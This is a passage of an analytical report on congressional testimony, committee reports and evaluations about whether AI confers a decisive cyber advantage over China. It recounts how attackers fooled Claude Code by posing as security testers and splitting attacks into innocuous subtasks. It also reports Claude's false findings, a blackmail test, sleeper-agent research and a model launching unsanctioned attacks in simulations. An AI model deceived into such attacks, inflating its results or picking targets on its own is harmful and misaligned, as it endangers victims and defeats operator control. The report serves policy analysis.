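The Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee took up the subject more directly on April 19, 2023. The committee's *The state of artificial intelligence and machine learning applications* (2023) lists the witnesses as Jason Matheny, president of RAND and a former member of the AI Commission; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; and Josh Lospinoso, a co-founder of the security company Shift5.

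FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported Matheny's warning that people could use large AI models to develop "very capable cyber weapons". In a summary of his testimony, Matheny said that the use of AI to create new cyber and biological weapons without reliable defenses against them kept him up at night. This is a severe form of the cyber threat claim because it adds that defenders would lack reliable protection, but it isn't a claim that the country with the best AI would win. In the scenario he thought most likely, the attackers would use models they had stolen from the United States or built with American technology and chips.

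That scenario is a better argument for protecting American laboratories and controlling chip exports than for building faster. A more advanced American model would also be more valuable to steal. Matheny offered the warning as an expert's worry, and the scenario he called most likely could still be improbable.

Senator Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's senior Republican, raised the main challenge when he asked about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that called for a pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. All three witnesses opposed a pause as impractical and militarily unwise, according to Defense Daily. Their agreement is less informative because the panel included no one who supported the letter. One of their objections was that an international agreement would be very difficult to broker. This is a fair argument against relying on a pause, but a government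 can reject a pause without starting a crash program.

Three weeks earlier, on March 30, General Paul Nakasone told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the United States had made great progress in staying ahead in cyberspace but had to keep improving because China and Russia were developing more advanced attacks, MeriTalk reported. Nakasone led US Cyber Command, the military's main cyber force, at the time and had more access to operations and intelligence than any think tank researcher. But Cyber Command would benefit if Congress agreed with him, and the public could not check the classified information behind his judgment.

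Outside experts, by contrast, can explain in public how a technology works, but they may not know how Cyber Command or the PLA uses it. Senator Joe Manchin opened another hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's cyber subcommittee, on AI in offensive and defensive cyber operations, by thanking witnesses from companies and academic institutions. The heading of Lospinoso's 2023 statement, *Testimony by Dr. Josh Lospinoso*, gives its purpose as providing "outside perspectives". Congress can hear officials in closed session, but the public has only the less complete part of the evidence.

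By June 2025, legislators were discussing AGI more openly. The House Select Committee on China held a hearing on June 25 called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members present, eight from each party. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

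Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, argued mainly that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI and that winning would be "necessary but not sufficient" without safety. Neither point is specifically about cyber conflict. He used "powerful AI" to mean systems far beyond today's, which he compared to "a country of geniuses" in a data center. If some of those geniuses were hackers, such a system could bring a very large cyber advantage. But nobody had built this technology yet, so the comparison is not evidence of how well defenders would cope with it. Clark's company competes in the race, so he had both unusual knowledge of the technology and a commercial interest in how Congress responded.

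Members pressed him mainly about control. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* about machines that escape human control, according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Representative Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail, and about research on AI "sleeper agents" that could behave normally for months before activating. Most arguments for a race assume that a country can control the AI systems it builds. A powerful system gives a country a cyber advantage only if it does what that country wants, and a system that escaped its control could be a cyber threat to both sides.

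The committee later held a hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified, according to *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*. Hacking is one possible way to take another country's AI, along with recruiting insiders or smuggling chips. Matheny's fear of stolen models connects such theft to cyber conflict, since a thief who got a model that was good at hacking would have the same tool as its owner.

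### Witnesses who wanted limits or talks

Several witnesses believed that AI could shift military power but didn't conclude that the United States should simply build faster. Stokes wanted to improve American systems, restrict China's, and negotiate. He thought that in early talks the two sides could rank the risks of different military uses, share some information about how they test their systems, and confirm that humans would stay in control of nuclear weapons. He expected little at first and said an arms control agreement with verification was perhaps decades away.

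Stokes's strongest reason for talking comes from the cyber advantage claim. If AI helped each side disrupt the other's command systems, leaders in a crisis might fear losing the ability to use their forces. Stokes warned that this could create "use or lose" pressure and drive escalation. If American commanders believed that China could cut their satellite links within minutes, for example, they would have a reason to strike before losing contact with their forces, and Chinese commanders would know it. A larger cyber advantage could thus make an accidental war more likely, including for the country that held it.

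Commissioner Randall Schriver doubted that China would negotiate honestly, noting that Beijing still called its spy balloon a weather balloon even though it knew the United States had shot the balloon down and recovered it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga shared this doubt and recalled that Xi Jinping had once promised not to militarize the South China Sea. He still wanted Washington to test an October 2023 Chinese proposal that nobody should use AI to manipulate social media. Exchanging pledges would have little downside, but an agreement would be harder to extend to network attacks because governments keep their cyber tools secret. Stokes also saw technical obstacles to verifying any agreement on AI.

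Clark's position was closer to the commission's, since he accepted the race and wanted the United States to win. Unlike the simplest argument for the race, his included safety as part of winning. The Manhattan Project recommendation sets a goal and a pace but no safety conditions, so it would need some to meet his standard.

### The limits of expert opinion

Expert testimony can establish how an AI-assisted attack might work and what Chinese military researchers have published about it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's reading of Chinese sources is good evidence that some PLA researchers were interested in generative AI by early 2024. Stokes's testimony is good evidence that public sources at that time revealed little about AI systems in use. Experts can also help Congress a great deal by saying when nobody knows something, especially when others speak with more confidence.

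Testimony is much weaker evidence about the size of an advantage. To show that AI makes a hacking team twice as effective, someone has to compare teams with and without it. Stokes, Matheny and Nakasone judged the direction in which AI was moving cyber conflict, and they may well have been right, but Congress can't determine from that judgment whether the gain is worth billions of dollars.

Agreement among witnesses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from a small group of institutions. Matheny, who testified in 2023, and two of the nine witnesses in February 2024 came from RAND. Luong came from CSET, whose studies also appear in the notes of both the AI Commission's report and Chapter 3. Matheny was CSET's founding director before he joined RAND. This overlap doesn't make the research bad, and both institutions know the subject well, but when one repeats the other's judgment,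 Congress may not be getting a second independent opinion.

Robin Cleveland, the commission's acting chairman, asked what signs would show that Xi had begun to trust AI more than his own commanders. Stokes replied that analysts were still working on this, and that he and Beauchamp-Mustafaga had attended sessions with "a wall full of possible metrics". He suggested starting with the systems that the PLA had put into use, then looking at its training materials and the names of its job specialties. Analysts could track such signs from year to year and report any changes to Congress. These signs would be less helpful for detecting a Chinese AGI project, which might begin in a company's data center long before the PLA had a system to train its soldiers on.

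## Incidents and test results put before Congress

Since late 2025, Congress has had more real incidents and controlled tests to compare with the testimony. But lawmakers can learn very little about AI from one of the most alarming Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft exposed a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that it calls Volt Typhoon. The leaders of the FBI, US Cyber Command and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned the House Select Committee on China about the group in January 2024. The following month, American and allied agencies reported in a joint advisory that they had found the hackers in the networks of communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

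The advisory does not attribute any part of the campaign to AI. The hackers got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment, then relied mainly on stolen passwords and tools already installed on their victims' computers, so their activity looked like routine administration. They had kept access to some networks for at least five years, so they must have broken into those by early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

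The Volt Typhoon campaign is strong evidence that China wants to be able to disrupt American infrastructure, but it doesn't show that AI helps China do so. It also weakens one argument for a race, because a state that can hide in a rival's infrastructure for years without AI doesn't need the best AI to threaten that rival. AI might let a group like Volt Typhoon work in many more networks at once, but the evidence for that comes from a different Chinese campaign.

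### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the September 2025 campaign. The attackers, whom it labels GTG-1002, targeted technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

The operators used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's Claude that can write and run software by itself. Because Claude's training discourages it from helping with attacks, they posed as employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude it was testing defenses. Their own software split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

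People chose the targets and made the important decisions, such as when to move from scanning to attacking and what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic based its estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. That figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much more the attackers achieved by using it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, later gave Congress a more useful preliminary estimate, that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. That could let a small gang carry out a kind of attack it couldn't before, while a government that can easily hire ten people mainly saves time and money.

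Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets. If that means three to five, the success rate was 10–17%. Nobody can tell from this whether AI raised or lowered the success rate, because no human team attacked the same targets for comparison.

Claude's results also included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries. The operators had to check the results, which took up some of the time they had saved. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source programs, and Graham acknowledged that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques.

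Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because the published report names no victims and omits technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could look for. Anthropic did share some of these traces with partners. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes Claude for cyber defense. But in the report it also makes the embarrassing admission that attackers fooled Claude, in some cases for up to two weeks.

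Graham had "high confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. He cited the network it used to hide its location, its choice of targets, and its working hours, which included lunch breaks and followed Chinese national holidays. Hackers can fake a schedule, but Graham stated both his confidence and his reasons for it, as analysts are supposed to under Intelligence Community Directive 203.

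### The hearing of December 17, 2025

On November 26, within weeks of the report, three Republican chairmen on the House Homeland Security Committee responded by asking Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to testify (House Homeland Security Committee, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Two subcommittees held the hearing on December 17, and its official record is *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

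Some members described the campaign in stronger terms than the evidence supported. Representative Seth Magaziner called it the first known AI-powered cyber attack "against our country", but Graham's written statement describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may well have been American, but the record doesn't establish how many. Representative Josh Brecheen said such attacks could now run with little or no human involvement, although people had made the main decisions in this one.

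Royal Hansen of Google told the members that adversaries were "deploying" new AI-enabled malware in active operations, but his written statement said only that they were "experimenting with" it.

The members drew different conclusions, and most of them were about defense.

| Member | Party | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Ogles | Republican | Share more threat information and add guardrails, without slowing innovation |
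| Josh Brecheen | Republican | Protect federal networks better and share threat information faster |
| Morgan Luttrell | Republican | Keep developing AI, because rivals would not slow down |
| Shri Thanedar | Democrat | Keep advanced chips from China and renew the information-sharing law for ten years |
| Seth Magaziner | Democrat | Hold back the chips and set minimum safety standards for commercial AI |
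| Bennie Thompson | Democrat | Examine staff losses at CISA, attract skilled immigrants and fund research |

Luttrell argued most directly for a race. Thanedar and Magaziner wanted to preserve the American lead in a different way, and attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. No member at the hearing proposed a national AGI program, and nobody called for a pause.

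Graham made the best argument for an American lead. He reasoned that the attackers had used an American model because American models were the best, and that their choice allowed Anthropic to detect them, ban their accounts and warn the victims. If Chinese companies had enough advanced chips, they could train equally capable models and attack without any American company watching. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who also testified, shared this concern.

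This argument gives a clear reason why a lead in AI would help with defense. It supports export controls much more directly than it supports a crash program, and Anthropic would benefit from controls that held back its Chinese competitors. The defensive benefit lasts only while the models that attackers can run privately are clearly worse.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attack and defense. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network with about 20 machines. An attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

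Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

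With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, so the improvement was probably real.

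*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven earlier models on the two ranges and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on an attempt added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. A well-funded government could therefore get more from a given model than a criminal gang could.

Models also improved on AISI's shorter tests. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI could not measure by how much, because its suite contained only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the new models solved nearly all of them.

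The argument for a national race starts from the claim that progress in AI greatly raises cyber capability, and these results are the best evidence for that claim so far. In 2021 the AI Commission had only a few demonstrations and a forecast to support it. Congress can now rely on repeated tests by a government institute that doesn't sell the models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared American models with two leading Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Both Chinese models are open, so attackers can run them on their own computers.

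The testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and then ran it on the ranges. For each model, they found the American model with the most similar results and counted the months between the release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and V4-Pro was five. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse.

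The overall estimate was a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treated the range results as weaker evidence because it had few ranges, and warned that the gap might not stay this small. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models of February 2026, but not with Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which were later and much more capable.

American government tests point to a similar lag in general ability. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 close to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released about six months earlier. CAISI (2026) had also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and the website Signal and Syntax summarizes that result as a lag of about eight months across several fields.

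These comparisons allow a rough answer to whether a leader could benefit before its rival caught up or repaired its systems, which is the second step in the argument. They don't measure the gap between the two governments, because they leave out any secret Chinese model and the models that American companies use internally before release.

Coates told the subcommittees that, according to Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, organizations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in equipment at the edge of their networks and fully fixed only about 54% of them. In the same report, mass exploitation of flaws on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list began after a median of five days. The two medians may cover different flaws, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But if repairs take weeks and a rival is months behind, a country with better AI could plausibly find new flaws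 and exploit them before anyone fixed them.

That supports a temporary cyber advantage, but the benefit Graham described has already shrunk. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which performed about as well on the range as a Claude model released two months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002. A similar group could now probably run a comparable campaign on its own computers, where Anthropic couldn't detect it. The campaign could also be cheap, since AISI estimated that a full range attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5.

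The evidence is weaker on whether China is pursuing a decisive cyber capability. The GTG-1002 case shows that a group with probable state backing wanted to use AI for spying. Z.ai and DeepSeek clearly want to build strong models, but they publish them for everyone, including the US military. That fits poorly with pursuing a secret weapon, although a hidden government program could exist alongside them.

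### Congress and the 2026 results

After Anthropic announced Mythos, House members attended a closed-door briefing with Graham and a colleague. An unnamed attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties focused on preserving the American advantage in AI, which "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power". Members also asked whether the federal government was using Mythos and what role CISA had.

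If the account is accurate, these members took the results as a reason to stay ahead, mainly through access to chips, and to have the government use the new tools. The account is one anonymous person's impression, so it can't show how many members held this view. Ogles, who missed the briefing, said he planned a hearing on Mythos.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also cited tests by Britain's AISI in its testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, as evidence that AI agents can now carry out complex cyber tasks. But it cautioned that the latest models followed long-term trends and were not a sudden jump. In support, it noted that researchers had correctly predicted a large rise in scores on a software engineering test.

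Whether AI improves gradually matters for a race, because gradual improvement gives defenders and rivals more warning. But programming scores are indirect evidence of hacking ability, and AISI's measurements of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest that progress on cyber tasks did speed up in the spring of 2026. AISI was unsure whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

The results give even less support to the last step in the argument, that a government program would secure a lead better than the alternatives. Private companies built both models without such a program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, notes that some skeptics considered GPT-5.5 as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Two American companies had thus reached a similar level within weeks of each other. Anthropic also started an initiative worth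 more than $100 million to secure critical software, so a private company was already using its lead to help defenders.

Advocates of a program could reply that companies should not decide alone who gets such powerful tools. That is a good argument for government testing and oversight, which Graham requested at the December hearing, but the government can do both without funding a faster race.

### From a test network to a prepared military

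A model that takes over a simulated company has shown a serious ability, but cyber dominance would require much more. The attacker would have to get into a prepared state's networks, stay hidden, disable many systems at once and keep them disabled.

In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts inside the network, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had gained access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A military command network may have no direct connection to the internet, so an attacker might need a spy, a corrupted supplier or years of patient work like Volt Typhoon's to get in.

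In one of two later tests that came closer to real conditions, Booz Allen, a large defense contractor, had models attack a defended network, from initial access to full control of its user accounts and permissions. Only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The company scored only what it could verify in the network's logs instead of relying on the models' claims, which was sensible given Claude's false reports in the GTG-1002 campaign. But it gave the models no supporting software, so the ranking may not apply to attackers who build their own.

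The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but never successfully attacked a fully hardened one. The model had improved more at finding flaws than at evading detection, where it scored 52%, compared with 51% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

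Stealth matters so much because it decides whether an attacker gets a second chance. Suppose a plan requires taking down five separate networks, and each attempt has a 60% chance of success, as the newer Mythos version had on AISI's range. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the attacker gets one try at each network, and the chance of taking down all five is:

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

If failures go unnoticed and the attacker can try each network three times, the chance rises to:

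(1 − 0.4³)⁵ ≈ 0.72

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and a hardened military network would surely be more difficult than the range. But it shows how the same skill could give an attacker either a low or a high chance of success, depending on whether anyone is monitoring the network.

The attacker must also be able to control its own weapon. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers in simulations. A commander trying to disable an air defense system without starting a wider war could not safely use a tool that picks additional targets on its own.

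The effects of a successful cyberattack have to last long enough to matter. At the December hearing, Representative Troy Carter cited the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages across the Southeast without damaging physical equipment. Criminals carried out the attack before today's AI tools existed, and the company restarted the pipeline within a week. Losing radar or communications for a week could be disastrous in a war, but to exploit the outage, the attacker would have to strike at the right moment, follow up with conventional forces, and stop the defenders from switching to backups.

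AI can speed up repair as well. Hansen testified that attackers knew about a flaw and planned to use it, but Google's Big Sleep system found it in time for a fix. Google was also developing CodeMender to repair flaws automatically. If such tools spread through military networks, an attacker could lose access that had taken years to acquire, perhaps just before needing it.

AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would give Congress much better evidence about defended networks. Tests on these ranges would not settle whether the advantage is decisive, the third step in the argument, because testers cannot reproduce a secret Chinese command system they have never seen.

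## Committee reports, commissioned studies and intelligence assessments

Anyone in Washington who knows how well a secret Chinese command network would hold up against AI probably works for an intelligence agency. The agencies send Congress an unclassified threat assessment every year, and the Pentagon sends a separate report on China's military. Legislators have also written their own reports on AI, usually after months of briefings. These documents take longer to prepare than hearing testimony, so they are a good place to look for the cyber dominance claim.

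None of the documents makes that claim among its main findings. The closest is an unsourced sentence in a 2025 House report that doesn't mention cyber attack.

### The Senate roadmap and the House task force

The Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page plan for legislation, on May 15, 2024. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, wrote it with Mike Rounds, who had asked witnesses about an AI pause in 2023, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. According to Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, the group prepared by organizing off-the-record briefings, the first classified briefing on AI for all senators, and nine "AI Insight Forums" in the fall of 2023, the last of them on national security. The sourcing is weak because readers can't trace a claim back to an off-the-record briefing.

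The senators encouraged committees to write legislation to strengthen the use of AI in American cyber capabilities. This implies that better AI brings a cyber advantage, but they didn't say how large the advantage would be or whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

The Senate AI working group acknowledged in its May 2024 roadmap that people disagree about what AGI means, and asked committees to define it, estimate how likely it is, and assess how dangerous it would be. Six months later, before any committee had published answers, the US-China Commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI.

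In the roadmap's largest request, the Senate AI Working Group asked Congress to raise funding for non-defense AI research to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. It took this target from the 2021 AI Commission report, so the roadmap, like that report, connects research spending to cyber conflict only weakly. Stimers, Wooten and Serafino (2024), in *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap*, note that each of the roadmap's eight sections contains several recommendations. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, reports that critics still found it short on detail and too focused on innovation.

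The House followed with a much longer report, which has 253 pages, 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, 2024). It came from a task force of 24 members, half from each party, that Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up in February 2024 to keep America "leading in this strategic arena" (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) describes the report as a consensus document.

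Members of the House AI task force spent almost a year consulting business leaders, officials, technical experts, academics and legal scholars, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). One principle they adopted was to identify whether AI makes an issue new, which is also useful when considering cyber conflict. An AI-written phishing email exploits the same human weakness as one written by a person, and the remedies are mostly the same, but a model that finds hundreds of unknown software flaws in a week may require a different response.

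The task force found that America's adversaries were adopting AI for military use and recommended better cyber security for federal computer systems, including AI systems, which amounts at most to a claim about a cyber threat. It also wanted "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, with the House Armed Services Committee taking a lead role in hearings, The Washington Times reported.

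The report came out on December 17, 2024, four weeks after the US-China Commission's. The task force's 24 legislators had studied AI for most of a year and wanted American leadership, but they did not propose a crash program themselves. They probably had too little time to respond to the Commission's Manhattan Project proposal, so its absence from the report doesn't show that they rejected it.

### "A decisive advantage before a conflict starts"

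The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was much more alarmed. Its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, called the Chinese company DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and accused it of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its chatbot's answers as Chinese law requires, copying American models, and using restricted Nvidia chips.

The 43 endnotes cite news stories, security companies, think tanks, Chinese laws and corporate records. The committee also met with American AI companies. It judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation, or training a model on the output of another company's model, and industry leaders told the committee they had "high confidence" that it had. OpenAI supplied details in a written statement, but it competes with DeepSeek, and the committee printed only part of the statement, so outsiders can't fully check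 the claim.

The committee's language was sometimes stronger than its evidence. It wrote that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. A few paragraphs later, it conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". The danger it described is also an old one, and a Chinese shopping app could collect data in the same way. The finding is not evidence of how well DeepSeek's models can hack.

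The House Select Committee on the CCP came closest to the dominance claim in its recommendations, where it wrote that an AI "weaponized and deployed by a U.S. adversary" may prove to be "a decisive advantage before a conflict starts". This could mean that China might disable American networks on the eve of a war. It could equally mean that AI would produce better war plans, or a propaganda campaign that broke an opponent's will to fight. The committee cited no source for the sentence and didn't explain how the advantage would work, and "may" could mean almost any probability.

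However, its advice suited that uncertainty. It recommended that national security agencies monitor Chinese progress toward highly advanced AI, "such as artificial general intelligence", by identifying the most important researchers, data centers, energy projects and chip smuggling networks. It also recommended that they include AI in war games and prepare contingency plans. These steps would help establish whether China was racing, as the US-China Commission had assumed, and would cost far less than building AGI.

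Most of the other recommendations were about slowing China down. The committee wanted to extend export controls to Nvidia's H20 and other chips, restrict remote access to data centers that use American chips, and reward people who report violations. It asked for a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models. It also wanted a federal agency to develop physical and cyber security standards to protect leading American developers from distillation and theft. The Manhattan Project proposal had not included such standards.

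The report begins by quoting an unnamed American AI executive who said that the US lead was "closer to three months" than to 18. The executive's remark gives no method, but the committee had other evidence that the lead was short. OpenAI told it that DeepSeek, not an American laboratory, was the first company to reproduce its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI had released the first of those models in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later. The committee treated the short lead as a reason for alarm. It is also a reason to doubt that reaching a capability first would bring a lasting advantage, unless the controls the committee wanted could extend the lead considerably.

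*The Select* (2025), the newsletter of the House Select Committee on the CCP, made a stronger cyber claim nine days after the report. It said that DeepSeek's tools had helped Chinese military research institutes develop models "with potential applications in cyber warfare and surveillance". The claim may be true, but it is not in the report, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding of the investigation.

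The 2026 committee document closest to this argument is the joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee on American companies' use of Chinese models. Those companies could reduce their exposure by switching to other models, regardless of which country was ahead in AI.

### The annual threat assessments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes an annual threat assessment on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. Unlike the congressional reports, the assessment expresses likelihood in the fixed terms set by Intelligence Community Directive 203 and makes no policy recommendations.

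In the 2025 edition, the analysts wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The directive defines "almost certainly" as a probability of 95–99%. But a country can become the most influential AI power by selling cheap, popular models, so the judgment doesn't establish that China was seeking AGI or a cyber weapon.

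The analysts also thought that the PLA likely planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate personas and "enable attack networks". The last phrase could refer to breaking into computers or to networks of fake accounts, which would fit better with the rest of the list. Even if it refers to breaking into computers, the claim is only about Chinese plans, which the analysts considered 55–80% likely.

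The 2026 assessment gave AI its own section near the front. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that the agencies increasingly described AI in strategic as well as technical terms but left out its role in disinformation. The National Intelligence Council prepared the text with the other agencies, using information available on March 14.

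The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that leadership in AI "provides the U.S. with first-mover advantage". This officially endorses an important premise of the argument for an AI race, but the Intelligence Community gave no likelihood, source or duration for the advantage and did not connect it to cyber conflict. It said only that AI has "the potential" to influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. The document's separate section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI.

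The analysts also wrote that America's lead in AI is driving other powers to build competing AI industries. Critics of a national program similarly warn that it would spur China to go faster. The agencies drew no conclusion from this effect, but Congress would need to weigh it against any benefit of being first.

The assessment also contains a rare official estimate of the damage a Chinese cyber campaign could do. If the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyber attacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to its transportation sector. This is a serious threat, because delayed trains and jammed ports could slow troop movements at a critical moment. But the dominance claim requires nearly the opposite of recoverable damage. The estimate covers only one sector, and the analysts didn't say whether they had allowed for better AI.

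The analysts' clearest example of one-sided cyber conflict is the 12-day war of 2025, when Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyber attacks or respond in kind. The passage does not attribute Israel's success to AI. Iran's weakness also did not end attacks from its side. In March 2026, a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company. The group may have exaggerated, but the case suggests that even when a state loses badly in cyberspace, groups linked to it can still do harm.

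The agencies made a much stronger claim about quantum computers, writing that early developers would gain an "extraordinary technological advantage" because they could break current encryption. They explained how this would work, added that nobody had yet built such a machine, and listed obstacles that make the timing unclear. They could have treated AI and cyber power the same way.

Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard came closer to doing so when she presented the assessment to the Senate on March 18. Presenting the agencies' view, Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, said that AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats and that both attackers and defenders would use it to become faster and more effective. She gave a likelihood for the cyber threat but did not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more, which the AI Commission had also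 left open five years earlier. She did not repeat the sentence about first-mover advantage.

Her example was an August 2025 operation in which hackers used an AI tool to extort governments, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. She didn't attribute it to a state. The GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic linked to China, would have been better evidence about competition between countries. She didn't say why she chose the August operation instead.

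The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that the agencies had understated cyber risks and China's strategy toward Taiwan, leaving policymakers badly prepared. The assessment's cyber section doesn't mention AI, which gives this criticism some support. The agencies finished the assessment before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so the published version couldn't take the model's test results into account.

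The assessment's omission of a dominance claim is good evidence that the agencies saw no decisive near-term AI cyber threat that they could discuss in public, but weak evidence about what they expect in the longer run. The assessment deals mainly with threats over the next year, so an analyst who expected AGI in 2030 might reasonably leave AGI out. The agencies also offer Congress further information in classified settings.

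### The Pentagon and the Congressional Research Service

Congress has required a Pentagon report on China's military for 25 years. The latest, the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), came out in December 2025 and mainly covers events in 2024. Its executive summary warns that Volt Typhoon had demonstrated capabilities that "could disrupt the U.S. military in a conflict" and says elsewhere that China is speeding up its work on military AI, but it doesn't connect the two.

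The body of the Pentagon's report on China's military links AI to cyber operations. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, China continued to invest during 2024 in military uses of AI, including cyber operations, drones, surveillance, decision-making and information campaigns. The article also reports that China expects AI to bring the next revolution in warfare but is still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) adds that the Pentagon saw China catching up in generative AI.

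This is the best official support so far for the claim that China wants AI for cyber conflict, and it is much more direct than the eight contracts in the US-China Commission's report. It shows investment, but doesn't show that the investment has produced results. Cyber operations are also only one item in a list of five, and a military that was counting on a decisive cyber weapon might give them more prominence, unless it had hidden the program.

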